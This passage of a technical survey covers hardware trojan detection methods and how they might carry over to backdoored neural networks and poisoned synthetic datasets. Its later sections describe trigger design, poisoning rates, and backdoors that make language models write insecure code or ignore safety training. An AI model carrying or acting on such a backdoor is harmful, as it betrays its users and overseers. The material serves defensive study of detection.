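Several groups have tried reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for the outcome of its actions and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) designed *DETERRENT* to produce shorter test sets than TARMAC and TGRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method by Pan and Mishra (2021). Their program builds a group of compatible rare nodes one at a time. The reward for each successful addition is the square of the group's new size, so large groups earn much more than small ones. A solver works out beforehand which pairs of nodes conflict so that the program can avoid them. After training, the researchers keep the largest distinct groups and generate one vector for each.

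On a MIPS processor, 1,304 vectors from DETERRENT activated 97% of 100 random four-node trojans. TARMAC activated all of them but used 25,000 vectors, while random vectors and a commercial test tool activated none. Gohil and colleagues state that DETERRENT's test sets are 169 times shorter on average than those of earlier methods. Two circuits account for nearly all of that average, because DETERRENT needed fewer than ten vectors for each. On the other five, the test sets were between 1.01 and about 5 times shorter.

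Gohil and colleagues also cite MERO's 0.2% on a MIPS processor as proof that MERO fails on large designs. That figure comes from Lyu and Mishra's tests with eight-node triggers, whereas DETERRENT was tested on four-node triggers, so the 0.2% is not comparable to the 97%.

*AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rewards a vector for activating many rare nodes, for activating rare nodes that are hard to control and observe, and for putting the circuit in a state unlike those that earlier vectors produced. The last reward makes the search less likely to repeat itself. Simulating the circuit takes most of the computing time, so Chen and colleagues also designed a version that runs the tests on a copy of the circuit in a programmable chip.

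Chen and colleagues inserted 50 trojans, each with three trigger nodes, into each of twelve circuits. On average, AdaTest detected 98% of the trojans and MERO detected 83%, and AdaTest's test sets were about half as long. In the circuit c7552, MERO brought every trigger node to its rare value at some point but detected only half of the trojans. Chen and colleagues use "trigger coverage" to mean the share of individual trigger nodes brought to their rare values, so their trigger coverage figures are not comparable with anyone else's.

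### One circuit in five studies

All five studies tested c5315, which makes it possible to see how much the results depend on the choice of trojans.

| Study | Trojans sampled | MERO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Four nodes, each below 20% | 99.1% | none |
| Saha and colleagues | Up to four nodes, jointly below one in a million | 43.5% | 85.9% |
| Lyu and Mishra | Eight nodes, each below 10% | 50.6% | 98.8% |
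| Gohil and colleagues | Four nodes, each below 10% | not tested | 99% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three nodes, each below about 11% | 50% | 100% |

The last row gives trojan coverage and the others give trigger coverage. MERO's result on the same circuit ranges from 43.5% to 99.1%, so a coverage figure means little without a description of the trojans used to measure it. A figure of 95% trojan coverage describes how a test set performs on triggers of a certain size and rarity, which the real attacker may not have used.

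Reimplementation also adds some uncertainty. Lyu and Mishra's version of TARMAC activated 98.8% of eight-node triggers in c5315, but Gohil and colleagues' version activated only 61% of four-node triggers, although fewer nodes should make the task easier. Chen and colleagues started MERO with 2,500 random vectors, while the original experiments used 100,000. The ranking of the newer methods is therefore less certain than the individual tables suggest. There is good evidence, from both the formula and several experiments, that MERO performs poorly on very rare triggers.

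### Every pattern on a few input bits

The methods so far make a trigger more likely to fire, but in practice none of them guarantees it. Combinatorial testing does guarantee it, but only for trojans whose trigger is a pattern on a few of the chip's input bits. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tried it in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* on a circuit that has 128 input bits for the key and implements AES, a widely used encryption standard.

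If the trigger uses two of the 128 bits, the attacker has 8,128 pairs to choose from and four patterns for each pair, which makes 32,512 possibilities. A single vector tests one pattern on every pair at once, which covers 8,128 of these possibilities. Eleven carefully constructed vectors cover them all. An eight-bit trigger has about 366 trillion possibilities, and 17,544 vectors cover them all.

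Voyiatzis and colleagues inserted trojans with various positions and patterns and confirmed that the guarantee held. The full set of 17,544 vectors triggered each eight-bit trojan between 43 and 272 times. A set of only 720 vectors, built to cover all six-bit patterns, also triggered every eight-bit trojan they tried, although its design did not guarantee this.

Random vectors did almost as well. A set of 720 covered 99.998% of all six-bit patterns, missing about four million of 347 billion. The advantage of a designed set is that it is certain to include every pattern of the specified size.

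The tester can do this without a netlist, knowing only the number of inputs. But the guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that uses more bits than the test set allows for. A trigger made of internal nodes can easily exceed that limit, because a single node deep inside a circuit may depend on dozens of inputs.

### Designs with fewer rare nodes

A designer can also make testing easier by leaving an attacker fewer rare nodes to use. Jayasena and Mishra (2023) explain where rare values come from in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*. If each input to an AND gate independently has a 50% chance of being 1, the output has a 25% chance of being 1. Feeding that output into another AND gate makes a 1 even rarer. Long chains of similar gates therefore produce rare nodes, but mixing gate types can counteract this.

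Circuits for the same function can differ a lot in how rare their signals are. Jayasena and Mishra compared six designs for a 64-bit adder and found the rarest signals in the carry-lookahead design, which had paths made entirely of one kind of gate. They also found that smaller circuits tend to have fewer rare nodes, because simplifying the logic often removes the gates that cause them. Chip designers already prefer small circuits, so they may give up little to get this kind of security.

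Setting the synthesis tool to produce the smallest circuit had a modest effect. On five designs of 10,000 to 300,000 gates, it reduced the area by 5% to 12% and the number of rare nodes by 3% to 12%. MERO then generated its tests 6% to 14% faster and TARMAC 18% to 28% faster. Jayasena and Mishra also report better coverage for both methods on the one design where they compared coverage before and after the change.

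A buyer who receives source code can run the synthesis with this setting, but the supplier chooses the adder. The change also doesn't remove a trojan already in the source code.

### Testing a processor without its netlist

Someone who buys a finished processor usually gets a manual but no netlist, so none of the rare-node methods above apply directly. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) works around this by studying a different processor whose design is published. This helps because processors that run the same instructions tend to share rare situations, such as a program trying to read memory at a misaligned address, even if their circuits differ.

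The researchers ran ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of an open processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and noted which signals seldom changed or seldom took one of their values. A script traced each signal back through the logic, and a language model turned the trace into a description of the event behind it. The model then wrote a small program intended to cause that event. If the program failed to compile, ran too long or did not produce the event, the error report went back to the model for another attempt. The finished collection had about 500 programs for 368 events. An earlier project in 2025, by some of the same researchers, had covered about ten events.

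Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two other processors, whose designs they used only to measure the results. Marocchino takes the same instructions but executes them in a different order internally. The programs caused 253 (83%) of its 304 rare events, meaning those that occurred at most 5% of the time under the benchmarks. PicoRV32 has a different instruction set, so a language model translated part of the code. The programs caused 86 (85%) of its 101 rare events.

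These results are among the most recent in the field, and they show that useful tests can carry over from one design to another. But each event counts as a trigger by itself, which is much easier to set off than four or eight rare nodes at once. For sequences of several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% elsewhere. Features that the published design lacks, such as error correction, also add rare events, and there would be no programs for those.

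Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model they chose partly for its low cost. It did worst on events that need long programs with many jumps between distant parts of the code. For these it wrote short loops instead. A stronger model might do better.

### What the inspector has to assume

Most of these methods start from a readable netlist, because the tester needs it to find the rare nodes and determine which inputs reach them. Chen and colleagues note that a tester can reconstruct a netlist from a finished chip by removing and photographing its layers one by one, but they assume that nobody has deliberately obscured the logic. For circuits with internal memory, most of the studies add that testers can load any values into the registers through test circuitry that many chips contain.

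A trojan is easier to activate if it is already in the netlist used to generate the test vectors. MERO and DETERRENT generate vectors from a trojan-free netlist and apply them to chips that a dishonest factory may have altered. In a bought-in design, the netlist may already contain the trojan. The wire that carries the trigger's result is then one of the rare nodes on the list, so, as Jayasena and Mishra point out, bringing every rare node to its rare value just once would set off the trojan. Lyu and Mishra's results are consistent with this. Of nine trojans from a public collection, TARMAC detected eight when it worked from the clean netlist and all nine when it worked from the altered one.

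Activating a trojan, however, helps only if someone recognises the output as wrong. Lyu and Mishra could compare the altered circuits with the originals, and Voyiatzis and colleagues could compare their AES circuit with trusted encryption software. A buyer of third-party IP has no golden reference and may have only a written specification. If the correct outputs are known, logic testing raises no false alarms about trojans in a defect-free chip, because an unaltered design never produces a wrong output. Test vectors that activate a trojan can also make its effect on power consumption easier to measure.

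The third assumption, that the attacker used rare nodes, is the most open to doubt. Voyiatzis and colleagues point out that conditions which are not particularly rare can combine into a very rare one. For example, if thirty independent signals each have a 50% chance of being 1, they are all 1 together about once in a billion vectors, yet none would appear on a list of rare nodes. Such a trigger takes more gates and wiring, which may make it detectable by other means. Detection can also tolerate moderate departures from the assumption. TARMAC detected one trojan with 14 trigger signals, five of which were not rare. Lyu and Mishra explain that a vector which sets all the rare signals to their trigger values still has a fair chance of setting a few common ones correctly by luck, but that chance shrinks with every common signal the attacker adds.

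## Inspecting a supplier's design when no trusted copy exists

The buyer of a circuit design, like the buyer of synthetic data, has no trusted clean copy (a "golden reference") to compare it with, because a supplier's trojan is already in the design and in every chip made from it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013) note in *VeriTrust* that most detection research had assumed an easier case, in which a factory alters some of the chips and the tester has a clean one for comparison. They consider trojans inserted during design more likely in practice, since a rogue designer doesn't need access to a factory.

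A trusted high-level model of the circuit could substitute for a trusted copy, because software can in principle prove that a design does exactly what the model specifies. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these proofs usually don't scale to large circuits, and the buyer may not have a trusted model at all. An inspector can also try to prove that the design obeys narrower rules, for instance that a secret key never reaches an output that outsiders can read, but a trojan that breaks none of the rules will pass. *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution* (Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) explains that writing such rules often takes manual work and a full understanding of the circuit.

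Researchers have therefore developed methods that need only the design and, in some cases, a set of tests. A supplier's trojan has to stay inactive while the buyer tests the block, so some of the logic in the file should have little or no effect in normal operation. The methods look for that logic in different ways.

The earlier trojan with three inputs is small enough to try them on. Its hidden gates corrupt the wire S when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. Call the correct value s, and suppose that the payload inverts it. The altered circuit then puts these values on S:

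| a | b | c | S when s = 0 | S when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Logic that a wire could replace

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced the earliest of these methods, unused circuit identification. A program lists every pair of signals in which one feeds the other, directly or through other logic. It then simulates the design on the ordinary verification tests and deletes a pair as soon as its two signals differ, allowing for any delay in registers between them. A plain wire could replace the logic between the signals of any remaining pair without changing any test result. In the example, the trojan's gates lie between s and S, which are equal in every row except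 the fourth. If no test produces that row, the pair (s, S) stays on the list.

Engineers already measure which lines of a design's source code run during tests, and a line that never runs is also suspicious. Hicks and colleagues considered this simpler check too weak because a line can run without its malicious part ever affecting an output.

They tried their method on the core of Leon3, an openly available processor, with three trojans, and it flagged all three. One trojan gives an ordinary program the processor's highest privileges, one lets a program read and write memory it should not reach, and one starts hidden code.

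The number of harmless pairs it also flagged depended on the tests. With the first trojan, the list began with 3,046 pairs. The tests that came with the processor reduced it to 103, and official tests for the instruction set reduced it to 87. Five well-chosen tests that the researchers wrote themselves then reduced it to 39, removing more than half of the remaining false alarms. Only one of those 39 pairs belonged to the trojan, which left 38 false alarms, the same number as in each of the other two experiments. A buyer with a poor test suite would have far more logic to examine.

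BlueChip, a system built by Hicks and colleagues, removes all the flagged logic without anyone examining it and adds a check that fires whenever the removed logic would have changed a value. Software then carries out the affected instruction by other means. The system stopped all three attacks, although after one the processor could not resume normal work. The added hardware slowed ordinary programs by about 1.4% and the software by about 0.3%. The approach works because a processor has a published instruction set that software can imitate. Many other bought-in blocks have nothing comparable, so their buyers would have to examine the flagged logic by hand.

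The tests can also be a weakness. Hicks and colleagues describe an attacker who adds tests that accept the malicious behaviour as correct. This would be easy for a supplier who delivers the tests with the block, so the buyer should check the expected results independently, as Hicks and colleagues did with their own software model of the instruction set.

### Inputs with hardly any influence

FANCI, a tool from 2013 whose name stands for "functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification", needs no tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. For each wire, it estimates how much each input matters, using a score called the control value:

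control value = (rows in which flipping the input changes the output) / (all rows)

In the example, a, b, c and s have 16 possible combinations of values, one for each entry in the last two columns of the table. Flipping s changes S in all 16, so the control value of s is 1. Flipping a changes S only if b = 1 and c = 1, which holds in four of the 16 combinations, so the control value of a is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for b and c. FANCI then combines the control values for a wire, for instance by taking their mean, and flags the wire if the result falls below a threshold. The mean in this example is about 0.44.

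Each input of an ordinary three-input AND gate also has a control value of 0.25, so a threshold high enough to catch this trojan would flag a lot of normal logic. If a trigger requires q inputs to all match, each has a control value of 1/2^(q−1), which is about 0.002 for ten inputs and less than two in a trillion for forty. Making this simple kind of trigger rarer therefore makes it easier for FANCI to detect.

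A truth table for forty inputs has about a trillion rows, so FANCI estimates a wire's influence from only a fixed number of them. The estimate doesn't need to be precise to flag a suspicious wire, because a wire with almost no influence will nearly always get an estimate of zero.

Waksman and colleagues tested FANCI in the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, a contest in which teams from several continents hid backdoors in designs of their own choice. Some of the designs came without source code or a specification. Waksman's team had about three days to analyse all of them and spent roughly an hour of manual work on each. They found every stealthy backdoor, including one that waited for a particular 66-bit code, but only a few of the frequently active ones, which FANCI is not meant to find because logic that often changes an output has a high influence score.

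The contest was a better test than a fixed set of benchmarks, because the attackers knew which tool they had to beat. But the result only shows how well FANCI works when its developers run it, and two of the backdoors took considerable manual work to track down. Waksman and colleagues don't state how many harmless wires the tool flagged. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the design, and some designs were too large for FANCI to finish analyzing within the three days.

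### Inputs that turn out to be redundant

Zhang and colleagues designed VeriTrust around the inputs that an attacker adds. They distinguish trojans that replace part of a circuit's specified behaviour from those that only add to it. Ordinary testing should find the first kind, because the circuit no longer meets its specification. The second kind needs at least one extra input to trigger it, and this input has no role in the circuit's normal function.

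To find such inputs, VeriTrust records which combinations of input values occurred in the verification tests. It treats the output for every other combination as free to take either value. In the example, suppose the tests covered every row but the fourth. If we fill in that row with 0 and 1, as in the other rows, then S always equals s, and a, b and c make no difference. VeriTrust therefore flags S as a wire that a trojan may control.

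Recording every combination would take too much memory, so the program stores groups of combinations, and only for signals that enter a register or leave the circuit. It then checks each of these signals with up to three procedures, starting with the fastest. First, it deletes the groups that never occurred from the signal's formula and checks whether an input disappears. If none does, a synthesis tool simplifies the formula. If that also finds nothing, the program tests the inputs one by one.

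Zhang and colleagues compared VeriTrust with unused circuit identification on 33 trojans in a system-on-chip built around an open processor, using the 17 tests supplied with it. VeriTrust detected all 33. Unused circuit identification missed four of the nine trojans in the netlist and several of the 24 in the source code. Its result depends on how the attacker arranged the gates, whereas VeriTrust examines the logical function, which the arrangement doesn't change. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because Zhang and colleagues had rewritten some of the trojans to exploit that dependence.

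The false alarms come from incomplete tests, as they do in unused circuit identification. If the tests never use some legitimate feature, the inputs that control it also look redundant. VeriTrust's final list was shorter than the one from unused circuit identification, but of the same order of magnitude. A person still had to examine it. The 17 tests took about 35% longer with VeriTrust running.

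### An escape and three replies

Zhang and colleagues wrote that VeriTrust was guaranteed to detect trojans that only add behaviour. A year later, three of the same researchers showed in *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) that trojans could escape unused circuit identification, FANCI and VeriTrust and still pass ordinary functional tests.

The same paper proposes the first response, which is to extend FANCI and VeriTrust to examine more of the circuit's behaviour. The extended versions make an attacker's work harder, but they need a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues don't consider them sufficient.

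Waksman and colleagues, who developed FANCI, argued some months before DeTrust appeared that nobody should use their tool alone. They recommend combining it with ordinary testing, because a backdoor with a normal influence score, which FANCI would miss, is active often enough for the tests to reveal it. They also want an engineer to look at the design, because in one of the contest's designs a person could easily see that the netlist was odd, although FANCI did not easily find the backdoor.

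*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) presents a third approach, an algorithm called HaTCh. The user must first specify a class of trojans by four parameters, and the algorithm then provably detects every trojan in that class. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) clarifies that the guarantee doesn't cover trojans that have no trigger or that a factory inserts later. The original design must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. A random-number generator doesn't meet this condition, so the inspector has to test its deterministic part separately.

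### Making rare branches run

The methods described so far list suspicious places without activating any suspected trojan, and someone has to decide which places are harmless. Ahmed and colleagues instead look for inputs that make the suspicious code run, so the inspector can observe what it does.

The method targets rare branches in the source code. It calculates the inputs it needs, whereas MERO finds its inputs by trial and error.

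The program first simulates the design on random inputs for a million clock cycles. Any branch that never runs becomes a target. Some triggers are not written as branches, so the program rewrites rarely active assignments as branches. It then simulates the design again and records the conditions that determined which branches ran. It chooses the untaken branch closest to the target, reverses the condition there, and uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy the changed set of conditions. The next simulation uses these inputs and usually gets closer to the target. The program repeats this until the target runs or no options remain.

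One of the test designs, an encryption circuit, contains a trojan that activates only when the input matches a single 128-bit value. A random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching it. But the value is written in the source code, so the solver only needs to satisfy that condition, and the whole search took 3.9 seconds.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the program took 3 to 13 seconds on seven altered designs from a public collection. It reached every target in six of them and five of six targets in the seventh. On larger circuits they built themselves, it needed up to 14 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory for about 1.7 million lines of code. A conventional model checker, which considers all paths at once, ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at just under 900,000 lines.

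The public designs had only one to nine target branches each. A large commercial block with many rarely used features could have far more, and reaching a branch doesn't show whether its behaviour is malicious. Trojans that are always on don't appear among the targets. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the wires flagged by FANCI or VeriTrust could also serve as targets, which would give an inspector a concrete run to examine rather than just a suspicion.

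### The Trust-Hub collection

Most of these results rely on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with inserted trojans, which gave the field a common set of examples. FANCI and VeriTrust both flagged every Trust-Hub trojan they were tested on. But a high score on Trust-Hub may only mean that its trojans are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues took 20 of its source-code trojans and found that listing the lines that tests never execute would have exposed them in their original form.

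The circuits are also small. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) report in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that the largest have tens of thousands of gates, while commercial chips have tens to hundreds of millions. People wrote the trojans by hand, so the collection contains the patterns that occurred to its contributors. This matters most for detectors that learn from the collection, which may learn the contributors' habits. Ahmed and colleagues made this objection to an early method that gave points for features seen in Trust-Hub trojans. They considered those features too specific to be of general use.

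### Detectors trained on netlist graphs

Many recent detectors are graph neural networks. A netlist converts naturally into a graph, with gates or wires as points and connections as lines between them. Each point starts with a few numbers that describe it, such as the type of gate and how many others it feeds. Each layer of the network combines every point's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after five layers a point's numbers reflect everything within five steps of it. A classifier then labels each point, or the whole circuit, as clean or suspicious. The buyer needs no golden reference or tests, but the detector's developer needs many labelled training examples, which usually come from Trust-Hub.

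Accuracy can be a misleading score for such detectors because trojan gates are so rare. The test set in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) had 157 harmless gates for every trojan gate, so a detector that labelled every gate harmless would be 99.4% accurate. More useful measures are recall, the share of trojan gates that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan. The paper's detector, which is simpler than a graph network and describes each gate by only five features, had a recall of 69%. In a harder test across four circuits from an older benchmark family, recall fell to 6% and precision to 4%. At that precision, an inspector would have to examine about 24 harmless gates for each trojan gate found.

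The paper attributes the collapse to features whose values depend mostly on a circuit's size and connections, so they mean something different in each family of circuits. According to the paper, graph networks should do better because they take more of a gate's surroundings into account.

Popryho and colleagues tested that expectation on larger designs. They trained three graph-based detectors on Trust-Hub, inserted harmless imitations of trojans into seven open designs with up to 1.8 million nodes, and ran the detectors on them. HW2VEC could process only the three smallest designs. It detected rare logic in the smallest but did not identify the trigger, and on the second smallest it did no better than chance at the rarest points. The other two, Netwise and NetVGE, could process the largest designs, but neither located the exact trigger. NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%. Guessing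 would score 50% if clean and altered samples were equally common.

Both better detectors come from the research group that ran the test, so the group had little reason to make them look bad. The imitations did no damage, and real payloads might leave clearer traces. Still, Popryho and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the failure, and more training data would not solve the problem they describe. A trigger can be many steps away from its payload, and a network needs many layers to connect the two. In a large design, that many layers take too much memory. Developers can split the graph into smaller parts, but this may cut the path that the detector has to follow.

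Other recent work raises similar doubts about how researchers test these detectors. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) notes that many studies use only a few Trust-Hub designs, such as an encryption circuit and a serial port. It builds a more varied dataset by inserting trojans into a range of designs, and compares four types of graph network on it. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) examines how results change with the way Trust-Hub circuits are split into training and test sets, and warns against crediting a better circuit representation for gains that come from reusing benchmarks. For example, if one version of a circuit is in the training set and another is in the test set, a detector can score well by recognising the circuit rather than the trojan.

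*An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (November 2026) still uses a selection of Trust-Hub circuits, including an altered version of s27, a circuit that originally had about ten gates. A good score on these circuits is weak evidence that the method would work on a commercial block with a million gates.

### Language models that read the source code

A buyer who receives source code can also use a language model to check it for trojans. *TrojanLoC* (2025) presents a system that detects trojans and locates them in the code. This saves time because an inspector can read a few suspicious lines in minutes, while tracing a list of flagged wires in a netlist back to their purpose may take hours. A language model can also use information that the other methods don't, such as comments and signal names. An attacker might mislead a model that relies on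 names by choosing innocent-sounding ones, but these can't affect FANCI's scores because FANCI doesn't use names.

Trust-Hub's trojans have been public for more than a decade, along with descriptions of what each one does, so they may be in a language model's training data. The model may then recognise a trojan because it was trained on that same file. Holding some circuits back from the detector's own training does not help, since the underlying model may already have been trained on them. Testing whether a model would find a trojan in a supplier's new design requires trojans that were not public before the model's training ended.

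## Rare-trigger testing applied to datasets and neural networks

Researchers often call a backdoored network a "neural trojan", which suggests that tests for rare triggers in circuits might also work on synthetic data or models trained on it. Several papers have compared hardware and neural trojans.

### Published comparisons

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) consider a company that buys a trained network from a vendor, much as a chip designer buys third-party IP. In their example, the network recognises the faces of people who may use a system, and a dishonest vendor has also trained it to accept a spy's face. They call this analogous to a hardware trojan because in both cases the product works correctly on nearly every input but behaves very differently from a clean one under a rare condition. Ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to expose the change.

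They also note that, unlike a chip, a neural network only approximates the right answer and its users tolerate occasional mistakes. An input that produces a wrong output is therefore not necessarily a trigger, and even a clean network raises false alarms, which a defect-free chip does not. In one of the federated CIFAR-10 settings, a clean network misclassified about a third of ordinary pictures, so an inspector who investigated every error would mostly find errors that no trigger had caused.

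The other difference is that the buyer has no golden reference, because they can't build the network themselves. A buyer of third-party IP is in the same position.

Liu and colleagues use chip-design terms, calling the purchased network a "neural IP", but none of their three defences is a chip test. They think existing chip-trojan detection is suitable only if the attacker hid the trojan in the network's structure or hardware. For a trojan in the weights, they screen out unusual inputs, retrain the network on clean data, or pass each input through a second network that distorts anything unlike its own training data. Screening stopped 99.8% of triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs. The triggers were printed digits shown to a network built to recognise handwritten ones. Such triggers are probably easier to screen out than an ordinary photograph with a small mark. Retraining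 reduced the share of triggers that worked from over 99% to under 6%. In the federated experiments, clients similarly trained on clean data, and the backdoor sometimes faded and sometimes survived.

Pan and Mishra (2022), in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, list three similarities between hardware trojans and AI trojans. Both consist of a rare trigger and a small payload, both leave the product working normally until the attacker supplies the right input, and a rogue employee or an outside service can insert either. The first similarity fits circuits better, because in a network that learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, an inspector usually can't tell which weights are the trigger and which are the payload.

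Pan and Mishra see one major difference between the two: neural trojans mainly cause wrong predictions, while hardware trojans can also leak secrets or disable a device. That difference has since narrowed, because backdoors can now make language models write insecure code or ignore their safety training, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US research programme TrojAI.

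*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also derives neural trojans from an older kind, but that older kind is malicious software, such as a program that arrives as an email attachment. The comparison therefore doesn't support using chip tests on networks.

### Where a trigger can lie dormant

MERO and its successors assume that the attacker built the trigger from rare conditions. This assumption doesn't fit a poisoned dataset, where nothing is dormant and every poisoned example can be read.

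A hardware attacker has an incentive to make the trigger rare, because rarity makes a trojan harder to find without making it less harmful once it fires. But a data poisoner has to repeat the trigger across examples, because a network learns the link between trigger and label from repetition. In the main federated experiments, the attack exceeded an 80% success rate only when more than 10% of each non-target class was poisoned.

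Other attacks need much less poisoned data. Reese and colleagues mention success with as little as 0.005% of the training data poisoned. That rate is only possible in datasets much larger than a delivery of 10,000 examples, where it would amount to half an example. In a dataset of 100 million, it would be 5,000 examples, which is still a lot of repetition.

The hard part of inspecting a dataset is therefore recognising the poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a person wearing glasses, and the attacker changes only the labels. No picture looks altered, but the mislabelled ones still have something in common, and statistical filters for datasets look for such similarities.

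In the published attacks on synthetic data, the generator produces poisoned samples at a set rate, although it could in principle hide a dormant trigger. The traffic-sign generator built by Aiken and colleagues altered about one picture in 1,500, assuming all classes are the same size. An inspector who requested about 4,400 pictures would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one altered picture. A circuit tester would need about three million random vectors to have the same chance of activating a trigger that fires once in a million. The inspector can request pictures at random, but must draw enough of them and be able to recognise an altered one.

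A language model with an ordinary backdoor does have a dormant trigger. But Liang and colleagues found that such a model passes almost none of its poison into the synthetic data it generates, so a buyer of that data has less reason to look for the backdoor.

The model the server trains on the delivered data is the closest match to a chip with a trojan, because the model's trigger also stays dormant during ordinary tests. Its units resemble circuit nodes, and its inputs resemble test vectors.

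Rare-node testing carries over imperfectly to neural networks because a circuit node is either 0 or 1, while an activation can take many values. The inspector has to decide which of those values count as rare. The backdoor also may not depend on rarely active units. Of the defences in the federated experiments, pruning comes closest to the rare-node assumption, and the attack usually survived it. Either much of the backdoor was in units also active on clean data, or the pruning stopped too early to remove it.

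In other respects a network is easier to test than a circuit. An inspector who has its weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect any unit or output, and use that to improve an input step by step. MERO has to flip a bit and simulate the circuit again to see whether that helped. Reese and colleagues note that a backdoor usually also responds to patterns that resemble its trigger. The inspector therefore doesn't have to find the exact trigger, although some attackers remove this advantage by training the network to ignore similar patterns.

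No published study appears to have tried MERO, TARMAC or any other rare-node method on a synthetic dataset or on a network trained on one. Studies of these methods use circuits. Chen and colleagues, for example, took their test cases from three families of benchmark circuits. The closest work on networks comes mainly from software testing and machine learning.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by counting the lines of code that ran. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that this does not work for neural networks, because a network runs nearly the same code whatever the input. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line in all 15 networks they examined. They proposed counting units instead:

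neuron coverage = (units whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) / (all units)

If a picture of a red car pushes five of a network's eight units above the threshold, that picture alone gives 62.5% coverage.

Pei and colleagues took the idea from software testing, but it addresses a problem that chip testers would recognise. In their example, a network has one unit that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it misclassifies a face as a car when both are strongly active. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this because they seldom include an image that strongly activates both units, such as a clown's face.

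Full neuron coverage might not reveal a backdoor triggered by a combination of features, such as a red nose. A picture of a pale nose and a picture of a red car would cover the units for noses and for red without ever activating them together. MERO also counts nodes one at a time, but it requires many activations of each, which gives combinations more chances to occur than neuron coverage does with its one required activation per unit.

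DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, compares several networks that do the same job. It starts with an input on which they agree and changes it in small steps. It chooses each step to lower one network's confidence in the original answer, keep the others' confidence high, and activate a unit that no earlier test has activated. Limits on the changes keep the input realistic, for instance by only allowing a picture to become lighter or darker.

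From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

The other networks take the place of a golden reference. Comparing networks trained on the same poisoned delivery would not help, because they would share the backdoor and probably produce the same wrong output.

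*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts another software technique, fuzzing, which makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that cause new behaviour. It records the activations of a chosen set of units as a list of numbers, and keeps an altered input if its list is far enough from every list recorded so far. Unlike neuron coverage, this method takes account of combinations of activations.

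Odena and Goodfellow tested the program on a digit classifier deliberately written with unsafe arithmetic. In each of ten runs, the program found an input that caused a numerical error, while 100,000 random changes found none. In another test, they compared a network with a less precise copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 standard test pictures, but the program found small changes that made them disagree on 70% of the pictures it tried.

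None of the experiments tested a backdoored network. In each one, the researchers also knew what kind of failure to look for, such as a numerical error or a disagreement with the original network. An inspector looking for an unknown backdoor can't specify the wrong answer in advance.

Neuron coverage has not proved a reliable measure, since it can look easy or hard to satisfy depending on the activation threshold. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random pictures of digits activate nearly every unit of a digit classifier at least once. Pei and colleagues set a higher threshold and found that all 10,000 test pictures covered only 58% to 84% of the units in three digit classifiers.

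A larger problem is that coverage is a poor indicator of how reliable a network is. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks and generated misleading inputs for each with three attack methods. They retrained the networks on these inputs, for a total of 100 networks, and then compared coverage with robustness, meaning how well a network's answers withstand small changes to the input.

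Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with another. Retraining on inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make the networks more robust. The study tested small misleading changes to inputs, not backdoors, so its results don't directly show how well coverage would find a trigger, but they give an inspector little reason to trust a high coverage figure.

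*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews similar criticism, including a study in which Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer test inputs when they took neuron coverage into account. The two main approaches that emerged from TrojAI are weight analysis and trigger inversion, not neuron coverage. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters without running it, while trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger.

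### Stimulating one unit at a time

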